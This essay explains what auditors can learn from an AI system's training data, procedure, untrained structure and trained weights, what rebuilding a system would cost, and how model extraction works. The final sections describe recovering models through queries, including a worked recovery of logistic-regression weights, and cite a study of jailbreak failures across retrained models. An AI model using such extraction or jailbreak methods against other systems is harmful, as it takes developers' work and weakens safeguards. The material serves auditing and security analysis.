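# Combining access levels in AI audits: when an auditor could rebuild the system, and which partial combinations to require

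## The four parts of an AI pipeline and what each shows an auditor

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of its developer, against stated criteria, by someone who did not build the system. The criteria may come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own claims about its product. Other industries have had such checks for much longer. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tests whether cars comply with federal safety rules, and the Environmental Protection Agency audits the fuel economy figures that manufacturers publish. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) takes the car industry as a model for what AI auditing could become.

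They sort auditors by their tie to the organisation being audited. An internal auditor works there. An external auditor is an independent party that the organisation hires. A third-party auditor, such as a regulator, journalist or non-profit group, has no such contract. Not everyone uses the terms this way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies with the most capable models, counts any genuinely independent assessor as a third party, even one the developer pays.

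Whoever the auditor is, the developer has to hand something over, and the choice of what to hand over limits the conclusions that the auditor can support. In 2023 Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, sorted the possibilities into four parts:

- the training data, meaning the examples from which the model learns;
- the training procedure, meaning the steps and choices that turn data into a model;
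- the untrained model, meaning the structure of the model and its surrounding components, without any learned values;
- the trained model, meaning the finished product with its learned values, or weights.

Cen and Alur kept the division a year later and also called the untrained model the "skeleton". The four parts cover the whole pipeline, from raw examples to finished product. Cen and colleagues observe that an auditor with all four could "recreate the AI system in its entirety", which developers would like to avoid. So it matters how much an auditor can learn from each part alone, because developers don't need to hand over the rest if the auditor can answer the question with one or two.

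Cen and Alur describe a tool that scores job applicants. It sorts each application into one of several job categories, uses that category's algorithm to give it a score between 0 and 1, and compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to recommend the applicant. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law that bars employers from using such tools without a yearly bias audit. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the tool discriminates against women.

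### Training data

For this tool, the training data might be several years of past applications, each with a label for success, such as a hiring decision or a later performance rating. An auditor can count how many applications came from women, ask how the developer obtained the records, and check whether anyone removed errors and duplicates. The auditor should also examine the labels, because a model trained to predict the decisions of recruiters who favoured men will learn that preference. Models often do worse on cases unlike those they learned from, so a mismatch between the people in the data and the people now applying is another warning sign.

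Some problems are hard to find outside the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites dataset audits in which researchers found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that earlier users of popular training sets had overlooked. An auditor with the data can also look for poisoning, where an attacker plants examples to corrupt the model, and examine whether the developer used copyrighted work lawfully.

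An auditor cannot tell from the data alone whether a hiring tool discriminates. Cen and colleagues point out that a developer could build either a discriminatory or a non-discriminatory system from the same dataset. At best, the auditor can narrow down which models are likely. Strict rules about data can't rule out discrimination either, since a developer could meet a requirement that women make up 40% of the examples and still train a biased tool on them.

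### Training procedure

The procedure includes the broad class of model, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, its settings, the quality checks, and the developer's rule for choosing the final version from several candidates. It also includes the objective function, which is the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower. For the applicant tool, an auditor reading these might discover that the objective rewarded agreement with past recruiters, or that the developer never compared error rates for men and women. Either finding would be evidence of how careful the developer was, and the auditor could make it without running the tool.

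Cen and Alur illustrate the value of this with Facebook. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merril and Oremus (2021) reported from internal documents that, from 2017, the formula that ranked posts in users' feeds gave emoji reactions such as "love" or "angry" five times the weight of a "like". The aim was to promote posts that got people to interact. According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, the company's own researchers soon suspected a flaw, and one employee warned that the change could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Its data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Cen and Alur say Facebook detected the problem in 2019. The public learned of it in 2021 through a whistleblower. Cen and Alur argue that an earlier audit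 of the procedure might have made the company justify the weighting or drop it.

That seems right, but an auditor in 2017 would have seen only the multiplier, and its effect depended on which reactions users gave to which posts. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the newspaper's account on these grounds, arguing that people used "love" some 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on what the feed promoted. (Facebook has since cut the weight of "angry" to zero.) The formula alone would have given the auditor good reason to ask how the multiplier changed the feed, but no way to tell whether it made the feed warmer or angrier.

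### Untrained model

The structure of the applicant tool would show an auditor its inputs, the sorting step, the separate algorithms, the score and the threshold, and how they fit together. Cen and Alur consider structure perhaps the most interpretable view of a system, and they think it is well suited to checking a maker's claims against the product. For example, an auditor could see that the tool takes date of birth as an input even though its maker advertises that it ignores age. But the structure doesn't show whether a tool has learned to give a gender input no weight, or to infer gender from hobbies and first names when it has no such input.

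The best-known example is Twitter, now X, which published much of the code behind its recommendations on 31 March 2023. Cen and colleagues treat this as similar to disclosing an untrained model. The code showed that the system drew half of the posts it showed a user from accounts the user followed and half from accounts the user did not. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Arvind Narayanan explained that Twitter had left out the trained models and the data for privacy reasons, so nobody outside could run the system to find out why it had shown a particular post to a particular person. The code also lacked the formula that weighs likes, replies and reposts against each other. Twitter stored the formula elsewhere because staff adjusted it often, and had to publish it separately.

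Narayanan also found in the code that Twitter's ranking formula multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The effect on how many people saw those posts could be smaller or larger than that, because reach depends on a feedback loop between how users respond and how the system responds to them. Only Twitter could have measured the actual effect.

The release covered more than one of the four parts, since it included code for training some of the models, which belongs to the procedure. In January 2026 X published a new version built on the architecture of the language model Grok-1 and promised updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. A release on 13 August 2026 added the code that filters posts and the working coefficients for the ranking signals, which count copying a link to a post forty times as much as liking it, according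 to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). Much of the configuration that Narayanan found missing from the 2023 code is therefore now public.

Published code may not be the code that runs. In July 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish the entire codebase, and The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026) reports that the plan includes inviting outside reviewers to compare it with the company's production servers. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, notes that earlier offers of transparency fell short. An auditor who receives code from any developer faces the same doubt and cannot resolve it by reading the code more closely.

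### Model multiplicity

None of data, procedure or structure determines how the finished system behaves. The same data or procedure can produce many models that behave differently, which is called model multiplicity. Black, Raghavan and Barocas defined the term more narrowly in 2022, to mean that models with equal accuracy on a task can differ in their internals. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) repeats this definition.

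Two equally accurate models can make different decisions about many applicants. Suppose a developer tests two versions of the applicant tool on 1,000 past applications not used to train either one, and each version gets 850 right and 150 wrong. The two may err on the same 150 people, or each on a different 150, in which case they disagree about 300 applicants. One version may spread its errors evenly between men and women while the other mostly errs by turning down qualified women. A developer who compares only accuracy has no reason to prefer either version, but the choice can decide whether a particular applicant is rejected. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes, however, that some arbitrariness may be acceptable in hiring, because people usually apply to several companies and would be worse off if every company's model rejected the same candidates.

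D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, put the idea in mathematical form. Let *F* be the set of all models that a given structure allows, and let *P* be the distribution from which the training examples come. Training looks for a model *f* in *F* with a low expected error

*R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)],

where *X* is an input (here an application), *Y* is the correct answer (whether the person would do well), and ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. The average runs over examples from *P*. Call *F*\* the set of models whose error is about as low as training can get it. If *F*\* has many members, the pipeline is "underspecified". Training returns one of them, and because it looks only at *R*, it cannot distinguish a member that judges applicants by their skills from one that has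 latched on to something which merely went along with skill in the old data. The two come apart once applications arrive from a different population.

To find out how often this happens in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of production-grade models that were identical except for the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices in training, such as the starting weights. The models were for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. Within each group, the models scored about equally on ordinary tests. But in every application, some diverged on stress tests, which probe particular weaknesses, for instance by scoring subgroups separately or altering the inputs.

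Newer experiments find the same thing in language and speech models, to varying degrees. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) five times with the same data and settings, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another, though randomness in how the model generates answers contributed to the gap. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training runs of a speech model. For Black speakers, the group the model served worst, the variation between runs was 2.7 times the margin of error a developer would have reported from a single run.

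For *PolyPythias* (2025), however, researchers trained language models of five sizes from scratch with ten seeds each and found the results largely stable, with some exceptions. Narayanan also offers a rule of thumb, without measurements, that two recommendation models with the same data and different algorithms will generally behave much more alike than two with the same algorithm and different data. If this holds, an auditor who has the data knows a good deal about the system's general behaviour. But the auditor cannot learn specifics this way, such as how the system treats a minority group or an unusual request. The seed experiments found their large differences in these specifics, which are mostly what audits are about.

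The three parts other than the trained model therefore give an auditor evidence about the range of systems the developer could have built, but only the trained model gives evidence about the one the developer deployed.

### Trained model

An auditor with access to the finished applicant tool can test it directly. The auditor can submit several thousand applications and compare the results by sex. If the tool recommends 30% of the men and 20% of the women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.67, which the auditor can compare with what the law allows. The auditor can also submit the same application twice, changing only the first name. Neither test requires knowing how the tool works, and the results apply only to this tool. For this reason, Cen and Alur consider the ability to query the trained model the minimum for a meaningful audit. They compare it to crash-testing a car, while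 an auditor who also has the weights can take the car apart and inspect every component.

However, the results hold only for the version tested. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, AI companies frequently updated their systems without giving outside assessors access to reassess them. Because of multiplicity, last year's audit may not describe this year's model even if the developer retrained the tool with the same data and procedure.

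Queries also cannot rule out failures, though they can prove that one exists. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so an auditor who finds no failure has learned only that the inputs tried so far were harmless. Outputs also don't show why a model makes its decisions. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions on every case in the data, even though gender influenced the decisions of one and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history.

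The weights help here. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot adjusts its answers to the user's politics. The auditor can train a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not hold the information in a form that it could act on. That failure is stronger evidence against the suspicion than a collection of innocuous answers. The same test would work for an applicant's gender. However, a classifier may miss information that the model stores in an unexpected way.

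Even with complete access to the trained model, an auditor learns little about how it was made. Under much of US law, blame depends partly on intent, as Cen and Alur point out. An auditor can't tell from the weights whether the developer knew that the tool disadvantaged women, tested for it, or was warned. To contest a decision, a rejected applicant may need to trace it to a choice somebody made, such as careless data cleaning or a crude objective. Doing so requires access to the data and the procedure.

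Models that the developer did not build also matter in discrimination law. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, which covers both credit and employment, a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even without intent. According to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), a lender may be liable if a rejected credit applicant can produce an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between the sexes. Such a model will often exist because of multiplicity, but finding it requires training alternatives, and the deployed model is of little use for that without suitable data.

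An auditor who has only the trained model may also find it hard to know what to ask it, a limit Cen and Alur list in their slides, *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*. If the auditor learns from the data that it includes few women over fifty, they know to submit applications from that group first.

### Black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

Most writing on audits describes access in a different vocabulary, borrowed from software testing. Casper and colleagues use four terms, starting with black-box access, which lets an auditor only send inputs to the trained model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs. White-box access extends to the weights, architecture and internal activity, and allows the auditor to fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access, a term they introduced, covers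 material about the model rather than the model itself, namely data, code, documentation, logs and internal test results.

The two vocabularies map onto each other as follows.

| Access | Training data | Training procedure | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | No | No | No | Inputs and outputs only |
| Grey-box | No | No | At most in part | Inputs, outputs and some internal information |
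| White-box | No | No | Yes | Yes, in full |
| Outside-the-box | Yes, if the developer includes it | Yes, as far as code and documents cover it | As far as code and documents cover it | No, only records about it |

Definitions of these access levels vary. Cen and Alur's own definition of "white-box" includes the training procedure and the source code, but typically not the data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a framework for investigating incidents, also includes the data and the whole training pipeline, and uses "grey-box" for access to logs and settings from a deployed system. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box, whereas Casper and colleagues require more. Readers who see one of these terms in an audit report or a contract should therefore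 check what the developer actually handed over. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that most outside evaluators of the most capable models had only black-box access.

White-box access to the trained model also gives an auditor the untrained model, since anyone who has the weights in their proper arrangement can see the arrangement. This is the only overlap among the four parts, and it doesn't occur with black-box access. If a system has several components, the auditor needs all of them. In the applicant tool, for example, the weights of a single scoring model would leave out the sorting step, the algorithms for other job categories and the threshold. An auditor with white-box access to the complete system lacks only the training data and the training procedure.

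## How all four parts together allow a system to be rebuilt

An auditor who holds all four parts at once has full pipeline access, and Cen and colleagues hold that such an auditor could rebuild the whole system. Whether they are right depends on what counts as rebuilding. It could mean making:

- an exact copy, which is a duplicate of the trained model with the same weights;
- an equivalent system, which someone trains anew and which behaves much like the original but has different weights; or
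- a successor, which is a new and possibly better system built with know-how taken from the original.

An exact copy of the applicant tool would give every applicant the same score as the original. An equivalent tool would be about as accurate, but because of model multiplicity it would score some applicants differently. A successor might be more accurate than both, and its maker could sell it to the same employers.

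Making an exact copy requires only the trained model. Weights are numbers in a file, and anyone who can read the file can duplicate it. A language model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a memory stick. The training data and the procedure add nothing here, and the structure comes with the weights. (Without the file, an outsider can try to imitate the model by querying it, with less exact results.)

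The other parts matter to someone who lacks the weights or wants to change the system. Data, procedure and structure together are enough to train an equivalent system, for someone who also has the chips and the skill. The procedure contributes most to building a successor, because lessons about training carry over to new models.

### The steps of a rebuild

A team that has a language model's data, procedure and structure, but not its weights, would start rebuilding it with the data. The team needs the data in the original proportions and, for a close repeat, in the original order. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could check every step. Two thirds of its training text came from ordinary web pages, 13% from educational pages, 12% from code and 8% from science and mathematics. Ordinary training software may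 serve the documents in a different order if the number of chips changes, so the researchers wrote their own software, which sets the order using only the dataset and a random seed. Two earlier open releases, *Pythia* (2023) and *OLMo* (2024), included tools that reconstruct which examples were used at each training step.

A team that receives the finished dataset also avoids the work of making it. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, used about 4.9 million chip-hours on a supercomputer to generate synthetic training data for its Olmo 3 models. The final training runs took about 1.5 million chip-hours in total, though on more powerful chips.

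Next the team needs the code and its settings, many of which change during the run. In OPEN-1B the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, rises for the first 667 steps and then falls gradually to a tenth of its peak. The number of examples per step doubles for the last tenth of the run. The software also skips five steps whenever the calculated adjustment to the weights is unusually large, which happened twice in 80,957 steps. Finally, the team needs the random seed.

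All this produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then train it in several more stages. They may use a smaller selection of data and longer documents, then example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimisation). In a last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software rewards success. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the release of saved weights from every one of these stages, together with the settings, data mixtures and code, for a model trained on AMD chips. Someone rebuilding a system also has to know which training runs the developer kept. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 released its model, then continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

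The trained model is still only one component of a product such as a chatbot, which also includes filters, standing instructions and tools. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that connects a model to its tools, often called a harness. It calls the model, runs the searches or programs that the model requests, returns the results and keeps track of the conversation. Even a single setting can change how the system responds. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the same weights in that Swiss model family either reason at length or answer directly, depending on a switch in the request. Someone who copies the weights but not the surrounding parts therefore has an exact copy of the model but, at best, only an equivalent of the system.

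### Why a second run gives different weights

Even a team that follows every step will seldom get the original weights. Without the seed, it starts from different random weights and takes the examples in a different order. Even knowing the seed may not be enough. Donaghy and colleagues note that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip each generate different random numbers from the same seed, and also round differently.

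Computers round most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Training chips split long sums among thousands of parallel lanes, and the order in which they combine the pieces depends on the hardware. Each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a difference in the last digit can grow over tens of thousands of steps.

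To measure the effect, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, took a published model with one billion weights and trained it twice more with the same seed, data, code and starting weights. They then gave every version the same safety training and recorded how often it failed to refuse each of about 3,200 adversarial prompts. If two models failed on each prompt equally often, the correlation between them would be 1.

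Versions that shared a single original run, and differed only in the order of the safety training examples, correlated at 0.985. Versions from runs with different seeds correlated at 0.814, and those from runs with the same seed at only 0.844, so reusing the seed made the models barely more alike. The two reruns used the same type of chip and the same software and still correlated at only 0.851 with each other, so different equipment does not explain this. The experiment directly tests what a rebuilder would do, though it covers only one small model and one kind of behaviour. It produced an equivalent model rather than a copy.

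Reinforcement learning adds a further complication because it uses one piece of software to generate the model's answers and another to train the model on them. Small differences in arithmetic between the two produce different probabilities for the same answer. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) traces much of the remaining variation to how many chips the model is split across, and presents a method that makes the two programs' results identical to the last bit.

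Engineers can also remove the variation from the main training run. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial model by recording and replaying the random elements of training. With careful settings, PyTorch, a widely used training library, can repeat a run on the same platform and version, but its developers don't guarantee the same result on another type of chip.

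Donaghy and colleagues achieved that too. They fixed the order of every sum, used one rounding method and computed each random number from its position in the sequence. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one) this way, and an outsider can replay any step on an ordinary computer and get identical numbers. However, their software ran about five times slower than standard PyTorch on the same 48 chips. That slowdown may be acceptable if it lets others check a run, but replaying the training is not a practical way to steal a model, since anyone who has the weights can copy the file.

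### What a rebuild costs

A simple rule gives the approximate number of operations in a training run:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the software works out how to adjust the weights.

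A model with seven billion parameters and two trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, training takes 2.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> chip-seconds, or about 58,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $117,000. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is about 1,200 times as large and needs about 69 million chip-hours, or $139 million.

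The assumed speed is a little optimistic for the H100, the NVIDIA chip that many of these projects used. Donaghy and colleagues measured about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second per chip with standard software on one machine of eight chips, but only 2.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> when six machines worked together over a slow network. The main run of the largest Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, used 5.5 trillion tokens and took 9.5 days on 512 chips and 35 more on 1,024, which is 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> by the rule above. Runs in *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, come to 2.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> for a one-billion-parameter model and 3.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> for a four-billion-parameter model, on the related GH200 chip.

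Newer chips are faster and cost more to rent. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) gives a price of $14.21 an hour for NVIDIA's B200 on Amazon's cloud. The last row of the table assumes that a B200 sustains 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Basis | Useful operations per second | Price per chip-hour | 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
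|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures | 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> | $2 | 58,000 hours, $117,000 | 69 million hours, $139 million |
| H100, speed of the Olmo 3 run | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | $2 | 78,000 hours, $156,000 | 93 million hours, $185 million |
| B200, cloud price of October 2026 | 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> | $14.21 | 26,000 hours, $368,000 | 31 million hours, $439 million |

The newer chip needs a third of the H100's chip-hours, but at that cloud price it costs more than twice as much. A company that owns its chips or rents them for years would probably pay less. In either case, a well-funded audit firm could afford the smaller model's training run but not the larger one.

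These figures cover only the main run. At $2 an hour, the main run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model comes to about $1.95 million, while *Olmo 3* puts the total at $2.75 million, including later stages. The share spent outside the main run varies a lot between projects. For the model in *EngGPT2* (2026), the main run took about 235,000 of 250,000 chip-hours, and the whole job cost about €500,000. Its chips averaged only 21% of their rated speed, so a real run can fall far short of the round figures.

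Small models can be very cheap to train. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes how a small laboratory trained a model comparable to Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B for at most $5,090, using about 22,500 hours on chips sold for gaming PCs. The cost of computing therefore protects a developer whose product is a small model much less than one with a frontier model. Cen and colleagues similarly point out that large companies can afford to train models from published structures, but small companies often cannot.

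### What counts as equivalent

The Open Source AI Definition provides a practical test of whether somebody has enough information to rebuild a system. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the established definition of open-source software, developed it to decide which AI systems should also be called open source. According to a post on the initiative's forum, draft 0.0.8 requires developers to publish enough information about their training data for a skilled person to build their own dataset and recreate an equivalent system, but not the data itself. For text from the web, this would include which version of each page the developer used, when and how they retrieved it, and how they split it into tokens.

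The drafters had legal reasons for not requiring the full dataset. EU copyright law allows developers to copy protected works to train AI, under certain conditions, but not to republish them. Requiring the full dataset would have excluded models that were trained lawfully.

The test implies that a developer who withholds the dataset but explains exactly how to assemble it has still given an auditor much of what they need to rebuild the system. But web pages change and disappear, so a dataset assembled two years later will not be the same.

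The test sets no limit on how far an equivalent system may differ from the original. Judging by Chang and colleagues' experiment, even a rerun with the original data, code and seed would fail a strict limit on differences between individual answers. A looser standard, such as similar average scores on common benchmarks, is more realistic and would be enough for most commercial rivals.

The test also doesn't take account of money, so the skilled person in the definition knows how to rebuild the system but may lack the means to do so. In the forum discussion, one software developer wrote that retraining a model like Mistral 7B, a small model with public weights, was "entirely outside of my budget or current capability".

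### What outsiders have rebuilt

Few developers release enough to meet the definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases. None includes the required data recipe, and in most cases "open" means only that anyone can download the weights.

The exceptions are the fully open model families, whose developers publish roughly what an auditor with full pipeline access would get. Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, includes the models, the full training code and a list of every dataset with its exact version. According to its announcement, Ai2 released five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters on 30 November 2026, along with code, logs and weights saved throughout training.

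The reruns by Chang and colleagues show that outsiders can use such material to retrain a small model and get a similar one. Most others have used it to build something new, which is unsurprising because nobody needs to reproduce weights that are free to download. *SwaFlow* (2026), for example, trained a different kind of language model on the public text collection behind Olmo 3, then published its own data order so that others can regenerate the examples behind any training step.

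OPEN-1B is another example. Its makers adapted the published recipe for OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, but trained on only 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what Ai2 had used for its one-billion-parameter version. On a set of standard tests, their model averaged 25.4 and Ai2's averaged 31.9. They had a good recipe and public data but fell short of an equivalent model, mainly because they lacked computing power.

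A small budget may be enough to rebuild a system in a narrower field. Lin and colleagues trained models that sort search results by relevance, starting from public text and using a handful of chips for most of their experiments. Their models were competitive with others that started from a large company's weights. The applicant tool is closer to this case than to a frontier chatbot, so its maker has more reason than a chatbot's maker to worry about an auditor who holds the data and the procedure.

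### Unwritten know-how

Besides computing power, the four parts may also lack details of how the system was trained. In the forum discussion, a long-standing member of the Debian software project imagined a developer who typed in the learning rate and other settings at the start of training and never wrote them down. Even an honest developer could not give those settings to an auditor. *Reversible Foundations*, a 2026 paper on a model with 120 billion parameters, describes a similar gap. The public code lets others repeat the process with their own data, but the paper says that logs and records of training sessions establish how the developers produced the weights "at a level finer than the code can express".

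Rebuilding a system also takes skill in fixing problems. The OPEN-1B team followed Ai2's published advice on keeping training stable, but the adjustments to the weights still began to grow slowly after about 116 billion tokens. The cause was an error in the team's own low-precision code, which returned zeros for part of the calculation, so Ai2's recipe could not have covered it. A rebuilder who changes anything, including the type of chip, may run into problems that the original developer never had.

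Public tools are narrowing this gap. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes Ai2's free training software, designed for models of up to around a trillion parameters. A team that would once have had to write such software can now download it. The main things still scarce are experience with large runs and the results of the experiments that led to the developer's choices.

Those results make the procedure so valuable to a successor. The OPEN-1B team had a second instability, in which the scale it used to round the weights drifted until rounding errors swamped them. The team ruled out five other possible causes one at a time before it found this one. It fixed the problem by recalculating the scale at every step, which slowed training by about 2%, compared with about 70% if it had given up low-precision arithmetic, the alternative it was considering. The fix is little more than one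 setting in the code, so a competitor who sees it can skip the search.

*LinMix* illustrates how much computing a search can take. Training one of its billion-parameter models took 233 chip-hours. The whole project, which trained thousands of small models to find good data mixtures, took an estimated 51,000 chip-hours, including failed jobs. The ratio is probably lower in industry, because a company needs fewer comparisons for a single product than a research project does. But anyone who receives the winning mixture can skip most of the search.

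Some know-how is visible in the model's structure instead. Ai2 (2026) reported in March that Olmo Hybrid, a model that combines two kinds of layer, matched Olmo 3 on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, after training on 49% fewer tokens. If each token costs about the same to process, that roughly halves the computing cost. A rival could copy the combination from the untrained model alone. With the procedure and its records, the rival could also learn how Ai2 compared the alternatives, which is more useful for designing its next model. Cen and colleagues likewise consider the procedure the most likely of the four parts to reveal trade secrets.

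The broader claim is true of an exact copy, but making one requires only the weights and the surrounding components, not the data or the procedure. For an equivalent system, the claim is true only of organisations with the necessary chips and experienced staff. An audit firm could retrain a small model, but only a large company or a government could repeat a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An auditor with all four parts would have little reason to retrain the system, because they would already hold the weights. The data and the procedure add the ability to build the next system, which the developer's competitors are best placed to use.

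## How much can be copied with fewer than four parts

A developer who withholds one of the four parts may still give away most of what someone copying the system wants. Anyone with the weights can make an exact copy of the model, and outsiders with only a customer account have imitated commercial models.

### Weights alone

Copying a file of weights costs almost nothing, but running the copy takes hardware. A model with seven billion weights fits on a single gaming graphics card. One with a trillion weights takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour costs $50 an hour, which is trivial next to the cost of training such a model.

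Someone who holds a copy of the weights can make a limited successor by training the copy further on new data. The successor would start with all the original's abilities, but the holder would not know how the developer produced them and could not repeat the process for a larger model. The holder can also query the copy any number of times without paying the developer or risking a ban, so having the weights provides everything that black-box access does.

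### Data, procedure or structure without the weights

Someone who has the data and the procedure can train an equivalent system. They do not need the exact structure, because the procedure states the broad class of model and standard designs for each class are public. Training a large language model costs too much for most people to do this. But a laptop could probably train the applicant tool on 100,000 past applications in minutes, so withholding its weights would do very little to protect its maker.

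Someone who has only the data still has to find a training recipe. Standard methods are enough for a tool that scores job applicants, but for a frontier model, finding the recipe could cost more than the final training run.

The procedure alone produces neither a copy nor an equivalent system unless the copier has comparable data. It mostly helps a rival building a successor with its own data and chips.

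Disclosing the structure alone reveals the least. According to Cen and colleagues, a developer can disclose anything from a general blueprint to the exact untrained model without necessarily sacrificing many trade secrets. A copier gets neither the learned values nor the data needed to learn them. However, a rival may already have suitable data. Cen and colleagues see disclosing the structure as a major threat to small companies, because large companies can easily imitate their models. For example, a big recruitment firm could use its own records to train a model with the applicant tool's structure.

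### What unlimited queries could recover

Cen and colleagues also write that infinite black-box queries would "in theory" be enough to fully reconstruct any trained model, so they suggest that capping an auditor's queries might be appropriate. Whether the claim is true depends on whether "reconstruct" refers to the model's function (its response to every possible input) or to its weights.

The claim holds for the function, at least in principle. If a system accepts a finite number of inputs, someone could submit them all and record the answers, and the resulting list would imitate the system perfectly without containing any weights. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10<sup>50</sup> possible ten-token prompts, which is too many to submit. In practice, someone copying the model collects answers to a sample of prompts and trains a new model on them. Because of model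 multiplicity, the new model may match the original on the whole sample and still differ elsewhere.

Queries cannot recover the developer's exact weights, because many sets of weights produce the same function. If two units in a layer of a neural network swap places and keep their connections, every output stays the same. A layer of 1,000 units has more than 10<sup>2,500</sup> such orderings, and no query can reveal which one the developer's file contains. Even unlimited queries therefore yield only an equivalent system, but that system may match the original on every input, so the difference in weights would matter little to a rival who wanted to sell the copy.

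The number of queries matters more. Identifying the exact values of seven billion 16-bit weights takes 112 billion bits of information. A yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, so the copier would need at least 112 billion such answers. An answer of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 supplies at most about 16,600 bits, which lowers the minimum to 6.7 million answers. Real text is much more predictable, so the true minimum is higher. Imitating the model's usual behaviour requires far less information than recovering its exact weights.

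Simple models are much easier to recover. Suppose the applicant tool scores one job category with a logistic regression, a common statistical model, on 20 numerical inputs. The score *p* then satisfies

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>20</sub>*x*<sub>20</sub> + *b*,

where the *x*'s are facts about the applicant and the *w*'s and *b* are the learned values. Each application and its score give one linear equation in 21 unknowns, so 21 suitable applications are enough to find them all. Here the copier does get the weights, up to rounding, because this kind of model has no hidden units to reorder.

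### Published extraction results

In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues showed that this kind of extraction worked against commercial prediction services, which let customers pay to query a model. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes a 2021 attack that effectively reconstructed an adapted version of BERT, a public language model. The developer had trained only the last layer, and the rest of the weights were already public. Many companies build products this way, so someone copying their models has much less to recover than the size of the model suggests.

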